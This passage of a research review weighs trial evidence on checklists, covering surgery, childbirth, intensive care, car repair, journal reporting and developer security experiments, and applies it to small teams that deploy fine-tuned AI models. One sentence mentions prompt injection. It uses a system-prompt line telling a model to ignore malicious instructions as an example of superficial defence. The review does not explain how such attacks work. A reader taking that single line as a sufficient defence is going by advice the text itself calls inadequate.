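A much larger trial, known as BetterBirth, tested a different WHO checklist, for childbirth. The checklist has 28 practices, which staff go through at four points: admission, just before pushing or a caesarean, within an hour after the birth, and discharge (*Nurses' and auxiliary nurse midwives' adherence to essential birth practices*). Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, including Gawande, report the trial's results in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (2017).

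The researchers paired 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh by size, type and location, then randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive the programme. Coaches, who were trained nurses, planned to make 43 day-long visits to each facility over eight months, twice a week at first and once a month by the end, and made 42.1 on average. A team leader joined every other visit to work with the managers, and each facility chose a staff member to promote the checklist. The programme supplied paper copies of the checklist, but no medicines, equipment, money or clinical training.

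Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs. After two months of coaching, birth attendants carried out 73 per cent of 18 measured practices, compared with 42 per cent in the facilities without the programme. This is a far bigger change than in Norway, partly because there was more room for improvement. For example, attendants in the comparison facilities hardly ever washed their hands properly.

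The main outcome combined stillbirths, deaths of mothers and babies within seven days, and severe illness in mothers. The researchers recorded outcomes for 99.7 per cent of the 157,689 women in the study. At least one of these events occurred in 15.1 per cent of births with the programme and 15.3 per cent without it (risk ratio 0.99, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). Deaths alone did not differ either. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 15 per cent reduction, which the confidence interval narrowly includes, but the best estimate is that the programme made no difference to these outcomes.

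Semrau and colleagues still consider the practices useful, since each has its own evidence. They suggest that care improved too little, or not in the steps that save lives. Proper hand hygiene reached only 35 per cent. Staff placed 79 per cent of babies on their mothers' skin, but only 19 per cent of babies were still there an hour later. Staff measured blood pressure more often but did not increase their use of magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Many facilities may also have lacked the skills and supplies to manage complications once staff noticed them.

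The blood pressure example applies directly to a team that fine-tunes a model. Running the saved test prompts will show that the model has started to answer harmful requests, but customers are no safer until someone retrains the model or restores the previous version. A checklist can prompt a team to run the test without giving them the time or knowledge to act on the result.

A trial in Brazil had a similar outcome. Cavalcanti, Bozza and Machado (2016), in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists*, randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to a checklist programme or to their usual care. None of the units already used such a list regularly. Cavalcanti (2015), in *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, describes the programme. On the morning round, a nurse read 11 items aloud for each patient, such as whether the patient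 still needed a urinary catheter. This took about five minutes in a pilot. A doctor wrote down goals for the day and read them out. In the afternoon, a nurse checked what was still undone and reminded the doctor on call.

The organisers followed up persistently. A specialist visited every unit to train the staff. Unit directors got monthly reports comparing their practice with set goals, and staff got text messages up to three times a week. If a unit stopped using the list regularly, the coordinating centre contacted its directors.

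An earlier conference abstract, *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* (2015), reported improvements in four of seven care practices. For example, doctors set ventilators to give smaller, gentler breaths 14 per cent more often, and the use of urinary catheters fell by 14 per cent. Staff also rated teamwork more highly. But 32.9 per cent of patients died in the units with the programme and 34.8 per cent in the others, and this gap disappeared after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate (odds ratio 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). Infections from central lines did not fall significantly either.

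Changes of 10 to 20 per cent in a few practices are probably too small to show up in a death rate that depends on many other things. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the individual items on the list, but good evidence that a five-minute daily checklist, even a well-supported one, is unlikely to save a noticeable share of very ill patients.

### After the coaches leave

The observers in BetterBirth returned to the same facilities in month 12, four months after the last coaching visit.

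| | Month 2, during coaching | Month 12, after coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Practices carried out, facilities with the programme | 73% | 62% |
| Practices carried out, comparison facilities | 42% | 44% |
| Checklist used at admission | 57% | 17% |
| Checklist used within an hour after birth | 74% | 35% |
| Oxytocin given soon after birth, facilities with the programme | 80% | 54% |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, so the programme lost about two-fifths of its effect on practice. Use of the checklist itself fell much further, so some practices had evidently become habits that no longer depended on it. Others declined, including giving oxytocin to prevent heavy bleeding. A study that ended in month 2 would have missed these declines, and one that counted only completed checklists in month 12 would have underestimated how much of the effect remained.

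Car mechanics in a trial by Jackson and Schneider (2013), reported in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, gave up their checklist completely. The researchers worked with the owner of an American chain of 11 repair shops and chose three shops at random. Mechanics there had a list of things to inspect, such as brakes, oil and wheel alignment, for periods of between 11 days and about a month. The owner wanted thorough inspections because they turn up more repairs to sell. A supervisor collected the completed lists every week.

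Mechanics filled in the list for 214 of 655 visits, or 33 per cent. All of them knew of such lists but had never used one before the experiment, and they stopped using them afterwards. Revenue per visit was about 20 per cent higher during the experiment and then returned to its old level. If the extra money came only from cars with a completed list, those cars must have brought in roughly 60 per cent more than usual, so the mechanics probably inspected other cars more carefully too. Revenue is also weak evidence of whether customers' cars were safer.

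Each shop had only two or three mechanics on duty, and Jackson called it "a very small experiment" in an interview with Milkman, *The Incredible Power of Checklists*. No shop got the list without the weekly collection, because the owner expected mechanics to ignore a list that nobody collected. The published version, *Checklists and Worker Behavior* (2015), nevertheless concludes that mechanics did not use the lists unless the firm directly monitored them. The return to zero when collection ended supports this, but a proper test would have needed a group with an uncollected list.

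Jackson and Schneider attribute the mechanics' behaviour to incentives, calculating that thorough inspections benefited the firm but not the mechanics. A thorough inspection takes time, and a mechanic on commission receives only about 18 per cent of what the customer pays.

The owners of a small AI company, by contrast, keep whatever a checklist saves them, so they have good reason to require a key for the endpoint and cap spending even when nobody is watching. But repeating the test prompts after each round of fine-tuning takes an afternoon, and most of the benefit goes to customers and strangers. If the mechanics are any guide, a team will drop these tests first when nobody asks for the results.

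Schneider's *Promoting Best Practices in a Multitask Workplace* describes later experiments at an auto repair firm, in which weak incentives to use checklists produced much better outcomes than strong ones. Under strong incentives, mechanics spent so long on checklists that they had less time for repairs.

### A form that nobody read

Most deployers have no coach or supervisor, and the trial here that comes closest to their situation took place at a scientific journal. The ARRIVE guidelines (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) set out what a paper about an animal experiment should report, such as the number of animals and how the researchers assigned them to groups. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but few papers follow them.

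Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a compulsory checklist would improve compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines. The trial included 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. Randomly selected authors got an email telling them to complete an ARRIVE checklist before peer review could begin, giving the page on which their manuscript dealt with each item. If they didn't respond to the email or to one further request, their manuscript went forward anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

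The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. Trained reviewers then scored each accepted paper against 38 requirements without knowing which group it was in. In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 papers (91 per cent) had come with a completed checklist. No paper in either group met all the requirements that applied to it. The typical paper met 39.5 per cent of them in the checklist group and 36.8 per cent in the control group.

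Full compliance was a very demanding target, and the trial could have missed small improvements in single items, because Hair and colleagues corrected for testing 38 requirements at once and planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30 to 50 per cent. For instance, the share of papers that said whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29 to 42 per cent, but this comparison was not part of the original plan. Still, the typical paper hardly changed, even though nearly all the authors had filled in the form.

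The only clear improvement was in describing how the animals lived, including their food, lighting and temperature. The share of papers that did this rose from 52 to 74 per cent. Authors could add these facts in a sentence, but they received the checklist after the experiment was over, too late to do a sample size calculation if they had not already done one. The same could happen if a website that hosts open-weight models required a safety form before anyone could publish a fine-tuned version. Uploaders would probably fill in the base model's name and the licence, but the form would come too late to affect how they chose their training data.

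The journal paid a small price too. The typical manuscript spent nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

Hair and colleagues contrast their result with results from ten *Nature* journals. After the publisher made a different checklist compulsory at the first revision, reporting improved more at those journals than at comparable ones. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a checklist can improve reporting more than the one at *PLOS ONE* did.

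Evidence from restaurant inspections in Seattle and King County is consistent with the ARRIVE trial. In 2005, the health department moved half of its inspection items to a checklist and left inspectors to recall the others. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* compares the two sets of items over more than 95,000 inspections and finds that the checklist had no detectable effect on what inspectors did. Raising a violation from "noncritical" to "critical" did have a pronounced effect. The department did not choose the checklist items at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the number of inspections makes a large effect unlikely.

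### Taking checklists away

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, tested the effect of removing checklists rather than adding them. They worked with a German bakery chain of 145 stores, whose staff had to record things such as when bread came out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked workers and managers which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The firm then removed two of the worst checklists from a randomly chosen half of its stores.

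Sales rose by an estimated 2.7 per cent in those stores, and fewer store managers left. Food waste, theft and scores from undercover shoppers did not get worse. The benefit came entirely from stores where regional managers had predicted that removal would work. Unskilled workers, however, became more likely to leave, perhaps because they had found the structure useful. When the trial ended, the firm abolished one of the lists everywhere and brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate production.

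The researchers chose lists that staff already disliked, so the trial cannot show that checklists in general do harm. It also measured sales, not the rare accidents that safety lists are usually meant to prevent. But it shows that managers can keep a useless checklist going for years, even when it does some harm. As far as Friebel and colleagues could tell, the harm came mainly from the message of mistrust the lists sent, rather than the time they took. Two founders will hardly feel insulted by a list they write themselves, but they may feel insulted if a large customer sends them one with 200 questions.

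### Follow-up and changed practice

The comparison below covers the five trials in which people received a checklist. It excludes the bakery trial because the bakery removed its lists.

| Trial | Did anyone follow up on use? | Did practice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, Norway (Haugen and colleagues) | Yes: advisers in the operating room, meetings, posted rates | Yes: antibiotics before the first cut rose from 55% to 63% |
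| Childbirth, India (Semrau and colleagues) | Yes, for eight months | Yes: 73% of practices against 42%, then 62% against 44% |
| Intensive care, Brazil (Cavalcanti and colleagues) | Yes: monthly reports, text messages, calls | Partly: four of seven practices improved |
| Car repair, United States (Jackson and Schneider) | Yes: weekly collection | Yes: list use rose from 0 to 33% of visits, then returned to 0 |
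| Animal studies, *PLOS ONE* (Hair and colleagues) | No: one reminder, and nobody checked the answers | Barely: one of 38 requirements improved |

Practice changed in all four trials with follow-up and hardly changed in the one without it. This comparison between trials is weak evidence that follow-up matters. If follow-up made no difference and one of the five trials was going to show little change for some other reason, there would be a one in five chance that it was the trial without follow-up.

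Other reasons are also plausible. The ARRIVE list was the longest of the five, and it reached people whose work was already finished. In the three medical trials, follow-up came with training, visiting experts and managers' backing, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to someone checking. Follow-up can also fail, as it did in a Dutch trial, *A multifaceted feedback strategy alone does not improve the adherence*, where intensive care units that got extra feedback on their performance followed two organisational standards no better than units that got only the standard reports.

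The evidence from within the trials is better because it compares the same workplaces with and without follow-up. The mechanics stopped using their list when the supervisor stopped collecting it. In India, use of the list fell by more than half after the coaches left, while practice in the comparison facilities stayed about the same. Some of that decline might have happened even if the coaches had stayed, because people tire of a routine. Neither trial tested this by keeping a group under follow-up.

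A checklist sent to deployers with no follow-up will therefore probably change little beyond the items that are quickest to do, but these trials do not establish this. A direct test would need three groups of small teams: one with no list, one that gets the list by email, and one that gets the same email followed by monthly requests for its latest test results.

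## What observers see when people use a checklist

People who follow up on a checklist often collect the completed forms, which show only that someone filled them in. To learn whether people did what they ticked, researchers have to watch them, record them or compare their answers with other evidence. In hospitals, researchers have repeatedly found that staff did much less checking than the forms suggested.

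### Ticked and done

In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case at their hospital. Patients' notes showed 100 per cent compliance with the surgical checklist, but observers found 3.5 per cent. The hospital then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, ran an education campaign and adjusted the process in response to staff comments. Observed compliance rose to 63 per cent. An audit of the notes could not have detected this improvement, because they already showed 100 per cent compliance.

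The gap was smaller at an American hospital that used sound recordings. The hospital had previously reported 97.6 per cent compliance, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, but the recordings showed that teams precisely followed the checklist only 73.6 per cent of the time.

For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues in Copenhagen compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations with video of the same operations. At the hospital, a nurse ticks off the checklist's 28 items on a computer screen. On average, nurses had ticked 89 per cent of the items, but the researchers counted only 47 per cent as done in the video.

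| Pause | Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Known allergies | 89% | 82% |
| Sign in | Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Sign in | Risk of heavy bleeding | 69% | 4% |
| Time out | Patient's identity | 100% | 100% |
| Time out | Surgeon's concerns | 91% | 69% |
| Time out | Anaesthetist's concerns | 89% | 22% |
| Time out | Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
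| Sign out | Operation performed | 100% | 94% |
| Sign out | Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 100% | 42% |
| Sign out | Equipment problems | 95% | 8% |

(The sign-out percentages leave out operations with no sign-out.)

The video figures understate how much staff did, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud during the right pause. Staff counted the instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. They also checked the oxygen monitor without announcing it. Introductions can't be made silently, so unless the teams had introduced themselves earlier in the day, about 40 of those 43 ticks were false.

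The pattern of ticks is suspicious too. Nurses ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items in each of 31 operations, and never ticked five of those items in the other 14. Such neat groups would be unlikely if nurses had answered each item separately, so some were probably ticking whole blocks at once.

*Enhancing Surgical Outcomes* (Gasoma and Marouf, 2024) reports much better results from 300 operations at Ribat University Hospital in Sudan. Averaging its figures for the items in each pause gives 98.1 per cent completion at sign-in, 95.4 at time-out and 94.3 at sign-out. Staff most often left out the introductions and, at sign-out, the name of the procedure, each in 29 operations. But the study combined observation with chart review, and its scale graded how fully staff documented each item, so its percentages are probably more comparable to the Copenhagen records than to the Copenhagen video.

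### The end of the job

Teams seem most likely to skip sign-out entirely. In Copenhagen they skipped it in nine of the 45 operations, though the records showed only three omissions. The share of people present who were paying attention also fell, from 86 per cent at sign-in to 77 per cent at time-out and 66 per cent at sign-out. In *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, which relies on records, 98.8 per cent of 5,145 checklists were complete. Sign-out was the most common gap in the other 62, and gaps usually occurred because someone, most often the surgeon, was absent.

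*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) describes an anaesthetist in Britain who remembered the sign-out only as staff were moving the patient onto a trolley, after the surgeon had left. By then the operation was over. The closest equivalents on the two-person AI team's list are reading the logs and holding the review on the planned date, which are both due after the launch.

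Aveling and colleagues spent 112 hours observing two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country. The British teams used the surgical checklist in every operation the researchers saw. Their hospitals audited its use and could discipline staff who refused, but the audits generally did not record how teams went through it. Some teams did the sign-in after the patient was unconscious.

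In the African hospital, nurses always ticked that someone had marked the surgical site, although the hospital had no surgical markers. One nurse ticked that a specimen was correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient. Nobody monitored the checklist there, but staff worried that an honest record might be used against them. As the observers' visit went on, use rose from a few operations to all of them, evidently because staff were being watched, but the forms remained as incomplete as before.

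### Doctors filling in a list alone

Operating rooms are crowded, so a better comparison for a developer working alone is a checklist that individual Dutch doctors filled in when they prescribed intravenous antibiotics. Its seven items included taking blood cultures, following the local guideline and writing down the reason for treatment. *The antibiotic checklist* (van Daalen, Hulscher and colleagues, 2018) compared the doctors' answers with patients' files at nine hospitals. The doctors did not know that anyone would check their answers.

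Doctors used the checklist for only 1,207 of 5,354 eligible patients, despite education, reminders and printed copies at every workplace. They answered "yes" to 5,020 items, but the patients' files contradicted 1,628 of those answers, about a third. Some of these errors hardly mattered, because the item did not apply to the patient (629 cases) or because the doctor had nearly complied, for example by taking one set of blood cultures instead of two.

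The error rate varied by item. Of the "yes" answers about writing down the reason for treatment, 9 per cent were wrong, compared with 53 per cent of those about following the guideline. A doctor can see in seconds whether the reason is in the file, but has to know the guideline to judge whether a prescription follows it. Many of these doctors probably believed what they ticked. A fine-tuner could also sincerely tick "we removed the personal details from the training messages" after a search that missed half the addresses.

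Van Daalen and colleagues found that patients went home sooner when doctors had both ticked and done more of the checklist items, but simply using the checklist was not associated with a shorter stay. This may be partly because the items are easier to complete for less complicated patients, though the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the type of infection. A study of 591 operations, summarised by Periop Leader, found a similar but much weaker pattern. Teams completed 77.1 per cent of items purposefully in operations with delays and 80.5 per cent in those without, while simple adherence was about 96 per cent in both.

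### Four ways a list could work

When a checklist does change what people do, the most obvious explanation is that it reminds them of steps they would have forgotten. Peter Pronovost, who led the Michigan programme on central-line infections, told Penn Today (*Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*) that checklists "work by improving recall" and by making minimum expectations clear. A British anaesthetist told Aveling and colleagues that staff do most of the items anyway, but occasionally someone forgets to check which leg to operate on. Airline checklists suit this purpose well. Those for the Airbus A319 average seven tasks, each described in no more than three words, and a pilot can usually confirm a task with one word.

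The surgical checklist may also work by making people speak to each other. If the benefit comes from the conversation, a team could skip several items and still benefit, but an audit that counts ticks would give it a low score despite a good discussion. Observers often see little conversation, however. The missing introductions in Copenhagen are one example. In another, Aveling and colleagues saw a British anaesthetist refuse to give his name because everyone knew each other. They concluded that introducing a checklist does not automatically improve communication.

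*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes how a checklist programme in Michigan gave nurses authority over doctors. The programme asked a nurse to watch each insertion of a central line, record whether the doctor followed the checklist, and stop the procedure if the doctor did not. Some nurses feared having their "heads bitten off", and some doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. The programme's leaders invited nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse called, but several reported that threatening to call worked very well. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution.

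The checklist also came with measurement and peer pressure. Each intensive care unit sent in its infection figures every month and received an anonymous comparison with the other units. Many staff had regarded these infections as a normal part of intensive care, and the comparison showed them that other units had fewer. Units displayed posters counting the weeks since their last infection, and staff met at workshops of up to 500 people. When a unit failed to send its data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive. If the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to leave the programme, but no hospital withdrew.

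Dixon-Woods and colleagues therefore call it a myth that a "simple checklist" achieved Michigan's results. Four of the five researchers had already made this case in *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009), a comment in *The Lancet*. *Checklists ain't all* (2010), a blog post about running a hospital, quotes their three conditions for safer care: simplifying what people have to do, measuring outcomes and reporting them back, and improving the culture. Nichols, in a piece also titled *Reality Check for Checklists*, quotes them on what a simple checklist can achieve: "on its own, not much."

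This account is plausible, but it was written in hindsight, when people can nearly always find reasons for a success. Nobody did fieldwork while the programme was running. Two of the five authors had led it, and the other three worked from the leaders' recollections, protocol and reports.

England's attempt to copy Michigan's programme offers some support. AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that only one of the 19 units truly transformed its practices and culture, and that the English programme's top-down, regulatory character affected how units adopted it. But English units were already following most of the recommended practices, so they had less to change.

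### The case for the items themselves

The social explanations are incomplete because a checklist also needs the right items. Michigan's units could design their own checklists, but all had to include the same five practices. A united team of nurses and doctors would still have had infections if it had insisted on a useless disinfectant.

Haugen (2019), a review of the surgical checklist, points out that the safety measures that improved in the eight-hospital study were directly related to items on the list, as one would expect if the items matter. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tracked practices that were not on the list. If those had improved as much, general carefulness would be the better explanation.

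The Dutch antibiotic checklist is a better example. Doctors filled it in individually, without a team pause or a nurse with orders to stop them, and using it still led to more appropriate prescribing. They also received education, feedback and reminders, so the checklist was not the only intervention. The ARRIVE checklist at *PLOS ONE* may have changed so little because it came too late to serve as a reminder.

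### The same explanations for one or two people

None of these researchers watched a software team of one or two people, so applying their explanations to small deployers is an inference.

Of the ways checklists help, reminding people of steps should carry over best to developers. A developer who switches off a filter to find a bug can forget to switch it back on, and a reminder is as useful to someone working alone as to a team of ten. But it helps only with tasks the developer knows how to do, and only if the developer opens the list. The Dutch doctors used their checklist for fewer than one patient in four. A release script that stops until someone enters the latest test results would probably work better than a document in a shared folder.

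Conversation between professions mostly does not carry over from surgery to model deployment. A solo developer has no colleague to talk to. Two founders already talk often, but they may still know different things. One may have changed the base model while the other is relying on test results from the old one. Reading the checklist aloud before a release could reveal this. But if neither founder has worked in safety or security, discussion alone won't supply the kind of knowledge that an anaesthetist brings to a surgeon.

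The right to stop the work helps most when a junior person sees a mistake and is afraid to speak. Two equal partners can already object to each other, but both want the release to go out. A nurse in Michigan, by contrast, had little to gain from hurrying a catheter insertion and could call someone outside the unit. A customer who refuses to accept a new version without its test results could be a similar check.

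Teams can compare themselves with their peers only if they all report the same measure. Michigan's units all reported their infection rates, but a company that hosts its own model usually doesn't know how often other companies' chatbots reveal a customer's address. A group of small fine-tuners could run the same test prompts every month and share their failure rates, but someone would have to organise it and follow up with teams that stopped reporting.

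A trial with small teams could show that these inferences are wrong. If solo developers with a checklist forgot familiar steps as often as those without one, helping them remember would not be a good reason to send it. If the same checklist helped pairs much more than solo developers, that would suggest conversation matters more. If teams kept running their test prompts just as often when nobody asked for the results, outside pressure would matter much less than Michigan's experience suggests.

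## Experiments that give programmers security instructions or a checklist

Programmers leave systems insecure for at least two reasons. Some know how to secure them but are thinking about something else, usually getting the program to work. Others don't know how. A reminder is enough for a founder who knows that a model's endpoint needs a key but forgot to set one. But a founder who believes that deleting customers' names makes their messages anonymous needs an explanation, because if only reminded to anonymize the messages, they would delete the names and tick the item.

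Researchers can tell these problems apart with experiments that give programmers the same task but ask only some of them to think about security, without explaining how. If the request alone makes a big difference, many of the programmers already knew enough about security, or knew where to look it up.

### Two flaws in 160 lines of code

In the most useful experiment for judging checklists, one group got only a plain request, with no checklist. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran it for *Less is More*, a study of code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product. They had 150 people review the same 160 lines of code online. The code let people register for a website and contained two flaws that the researchers had planted. Of the reviewers, 71 per cent had worked as developers for three years or more, and 65 per cent reviewed code every day.

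One flaw was that when the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the whole database request to a log file, including the user's email address and password data. This exposes the data to anyone who can read the logs, usually more people than can read the user database.

The other flaw was the use of MD5 to protect passwords. A well-built website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself, and compares hashes when someone logs in. A hash is the same kind of computed fingerprint that identifies a model file. MD5 is an old way of computing hashes, designed to be fast, so a thief who has stolen the hashes can quickly try huge numbers of likely passwords until one matches.

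A careful reader can spot the leaking log without much special knowledge, but will recognize MD5 in the code as a problem only if they know that it is unsafe.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four conditions. One group got no security instruction. The second group's instruction included a definition of a vulnerability and a statement that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, shortened from the 78 items in OWASP's code review guide, and some did not apply to this code. The other had seven, all relevant. Each checklist included items that pointed to the two flaws, and the software warned reviewers who tried to finish with items unanswered.

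| Condition | Reviewers | Found the leaking log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with the tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61 per cent for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68 per cent.)

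The instruction takes a few seconds to read, yet it about tripled the probability that a reviewer found at least one flaw. Braz and colleagues report that 84 of the 117 reviewers who got the instruction found one (72 per cent), compared with 8 of the 33 who did not get it (24 per cent). They describe the instruction as making detection eight times as likely, but eight is the odds ratio.

Because reviewers were assigned at random, the groups should have had similar knowledge of MD5, yet 21 per cent reported the flaw without the instruction and 61 per cent with it. So about 40 per cent of reviewers could have found the flaw but would not have looked for it without the instruction. However, when Braz and colleagues asked people in the group without instructions why they had missed MD5, ten mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience and only five mentioned concentrating on something else. Some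 of the ten could probably have found it if asked to look.

Of the 16 people who missed MD5 despite the instruction, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. One reviewer with a checklist considered the use of MD5 and approved it: "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

### What the checklists added

Neither checklist made a detectable difference beyond the plain instruction. Braz and colleagues suggest that teams keep reviews simple and use instructions instead of checklists, but the data are too imprecise to support much confidence in that advice.

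With the 22-item list, 57 per cent of reviewers found MD5, about 4 percentage points fewer than with the instruction alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from roughly minus 26 points to plus 18, so the list might have made reviewers much worse or helped nearly one in five of them find a flaw they would have missed. The interval for the leaking log is about as wide. With the tailored list, the estimated difference for MD5 is plus 7 points, with an interval from minus 13 to plus 28.

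Combining the two checklist groups makes the estimate only a little more precise. Reviewers in these groups found MD5 in 48 of 76 reviews, 2 percentage points more than with the instruction alone, and the interval for the difference still runs from minus 16 to plus 21. An experiment would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 61 to 76 per cent. Braz and colleagues calculated the sample size they needed to test the instruction, and they acknowledge that this calculation does not cover the comparison between the instruction and the checklists.

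Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 15. The final sample has 76 people with a checklist and 74 without, so the checklists do not seem to have made many more people quit. But someone who completes a long online exercise in return for a five-dollar donation to charity is probably more conscientious than the average developer, and may need a checklist less.

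In their comments, 32 of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist said it was helpful, though ten said they could find the flaws without it. Eight said it made them recheck the code for the leaking log. Three looked up MD5 because of it, so a checklist can prompt reviewers to fill gaps in their knowledge. Others read the checklist only after their review or ignored it.

Earlier experiments on checklists for inspecting software also had mixed results. Among those that Braz and colleagues summarise, one found that students with a checklist discovered more problems and raised half as many false alarms, while three others found no significant difference.

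For anyone deciding whether to send a checklist, the biggest gap in the experiment is that nobody received a checklist without the instruction. A document with "security" in its title also prompts readers to think about security. If a deployer would otherwise have received nothing, the relevant comparison is between the first row of the table, where detection of MD5 was 21 per cent, and the last two, where it was 57 and 68 per cent. That comparison suggests that sending a checklist is a very good idea, although a one-line message might work as well.

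However, that comparison overstates the effect of a checklist sent by email. The reviewers read their instruction just before they started, and reviewing was their only task. A founder who reads the OWASP Top 10 in March and releases a new version of a chatbot in June gets no such reminder just before the release.

### Writing the code instead of reviewing it

Programmers have to solve problems that reviewers only have to notice. Researchers at the University of Bonn and their colleagues tested this with a password-storage task.

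In the version with students, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 students up to eight hours to build the registration process for a university social network. They told half to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Of the students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. In the other half, only two tried and neither succeeded.

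Many of the students who failed claimed that they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers, for 100 or 200 euros, to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They told the freelancers only afterwards that the job was an experiment. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew from the start that they were in a study.

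| Experiment | Secure when told | Secure when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Naiakshina and colleagues, 2018) | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers on an apparently real job (Naiakshina and colleagues, 2019) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study (Danilova and colleagues) | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

(The 2019 row covers first submissions and leaves out one freelancer who suspected a study.)

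The results are surprisingly consistent for such small groups. Most participants protected the passwords when the client asked them to, but few did so without being asked, even when they believed the site would have real users. This casts doubt on the students' claim that they would have protected the passwords for a real employer.

But in the 2019 experiment, any hash counted as secure, including MD5, the method that Braz and colleagues planted as a flaw. Of the 13 freelancers who delivered a secure first version after being told to, five had used MD5. The researchers also scored each solution from 0 to 7, where 6 roughly corresponds to good industry practice. The instruction raised the number of freelancers whose first version counted as secure from 4 to 13, but the number who scored 6 only from 2 to 5.

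The researchers then asked everyone who had stored passwords as plain text to store them securely. By the end, all 43 freelancers had either thought of security themselves or heard about it from the client. Still, only 29 had used a hash, and 11 scored 6.

The other 14 freelancers lacked security knowledge. Eight used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed in a second with a free tool. One of them considered it "very tough to decrypt". Six used encryption that can be undone with a key, and nearly all of them built the key from the website's name. Another freelancer answered the request with "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added plain MD5 ten minutes later.

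An AI team that reads "protect the assistant against prompt injection" could make the same kind of mistake by only adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ignore malicious instructions.

### Plans, standards and copied code

If programmers forget security because they rush into the work, making them plan first might help. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password. They told some to write a specification first, describing how the code should behave, but did not mention security. On the same kind of 7-point scale, these developers averaged 1.03 points and the rest averaged 0.47. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.024), but both averages are very poor. Only two of the 138 reached 6 points, and 85 scored zero.

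Hallett and colleagues also asked whether the developers had referred to a standard for password storage. Of the 36 who answered yes, 20 scored zero. Some may have misunderstood the standard, and others may have overstated what they did. Either way, a deployer's statement that it "follows OWASP guidance" is weak evidence about its system.

The researchers conclude that lists of what developers must do are not working. This may be true, but their experiment did not give anyone a list. They also paid participants five pounds and accepted rough code that did not have to run, so some of the low scores may reflect little effort. They make a better point when they warn that repeated reminders could lead to "security fatigue", though none of these experiments repeated an instruction over a long period.

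Students in Bonn with little knowledge could still get a good result by copying code. All 12 who stored passwords securely had copied the security code from websites, and none who wrote it themselves succeeded. The programming framework also affected the scores. Half of the students used Spring, which has password protection built in but not switched on by default, and every secure solution in that group scored 6. The others used a framework that left the details to the programmer, and their secure solutions scored between 2 and 6.

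How well copying works depends on the source. One student copied a setting from a 2013 tutorial, and it was ten times weaker than the one recommended by the time of the experiment. A checklist for AI deployers can go out of date much faster than that tutorial did.

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran a laboratory experiment on how much the source of information matters. They gave 54 Android programmers, most of them students, four short tasks, such as storing a user's login details on a phone. Some could use only Google's official documentation, some only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and some only two books. The rest could use whatever they liked. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution to every task.

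| Source | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|
| Official documentation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Books | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Free choice | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 18 of 35 (51%) |

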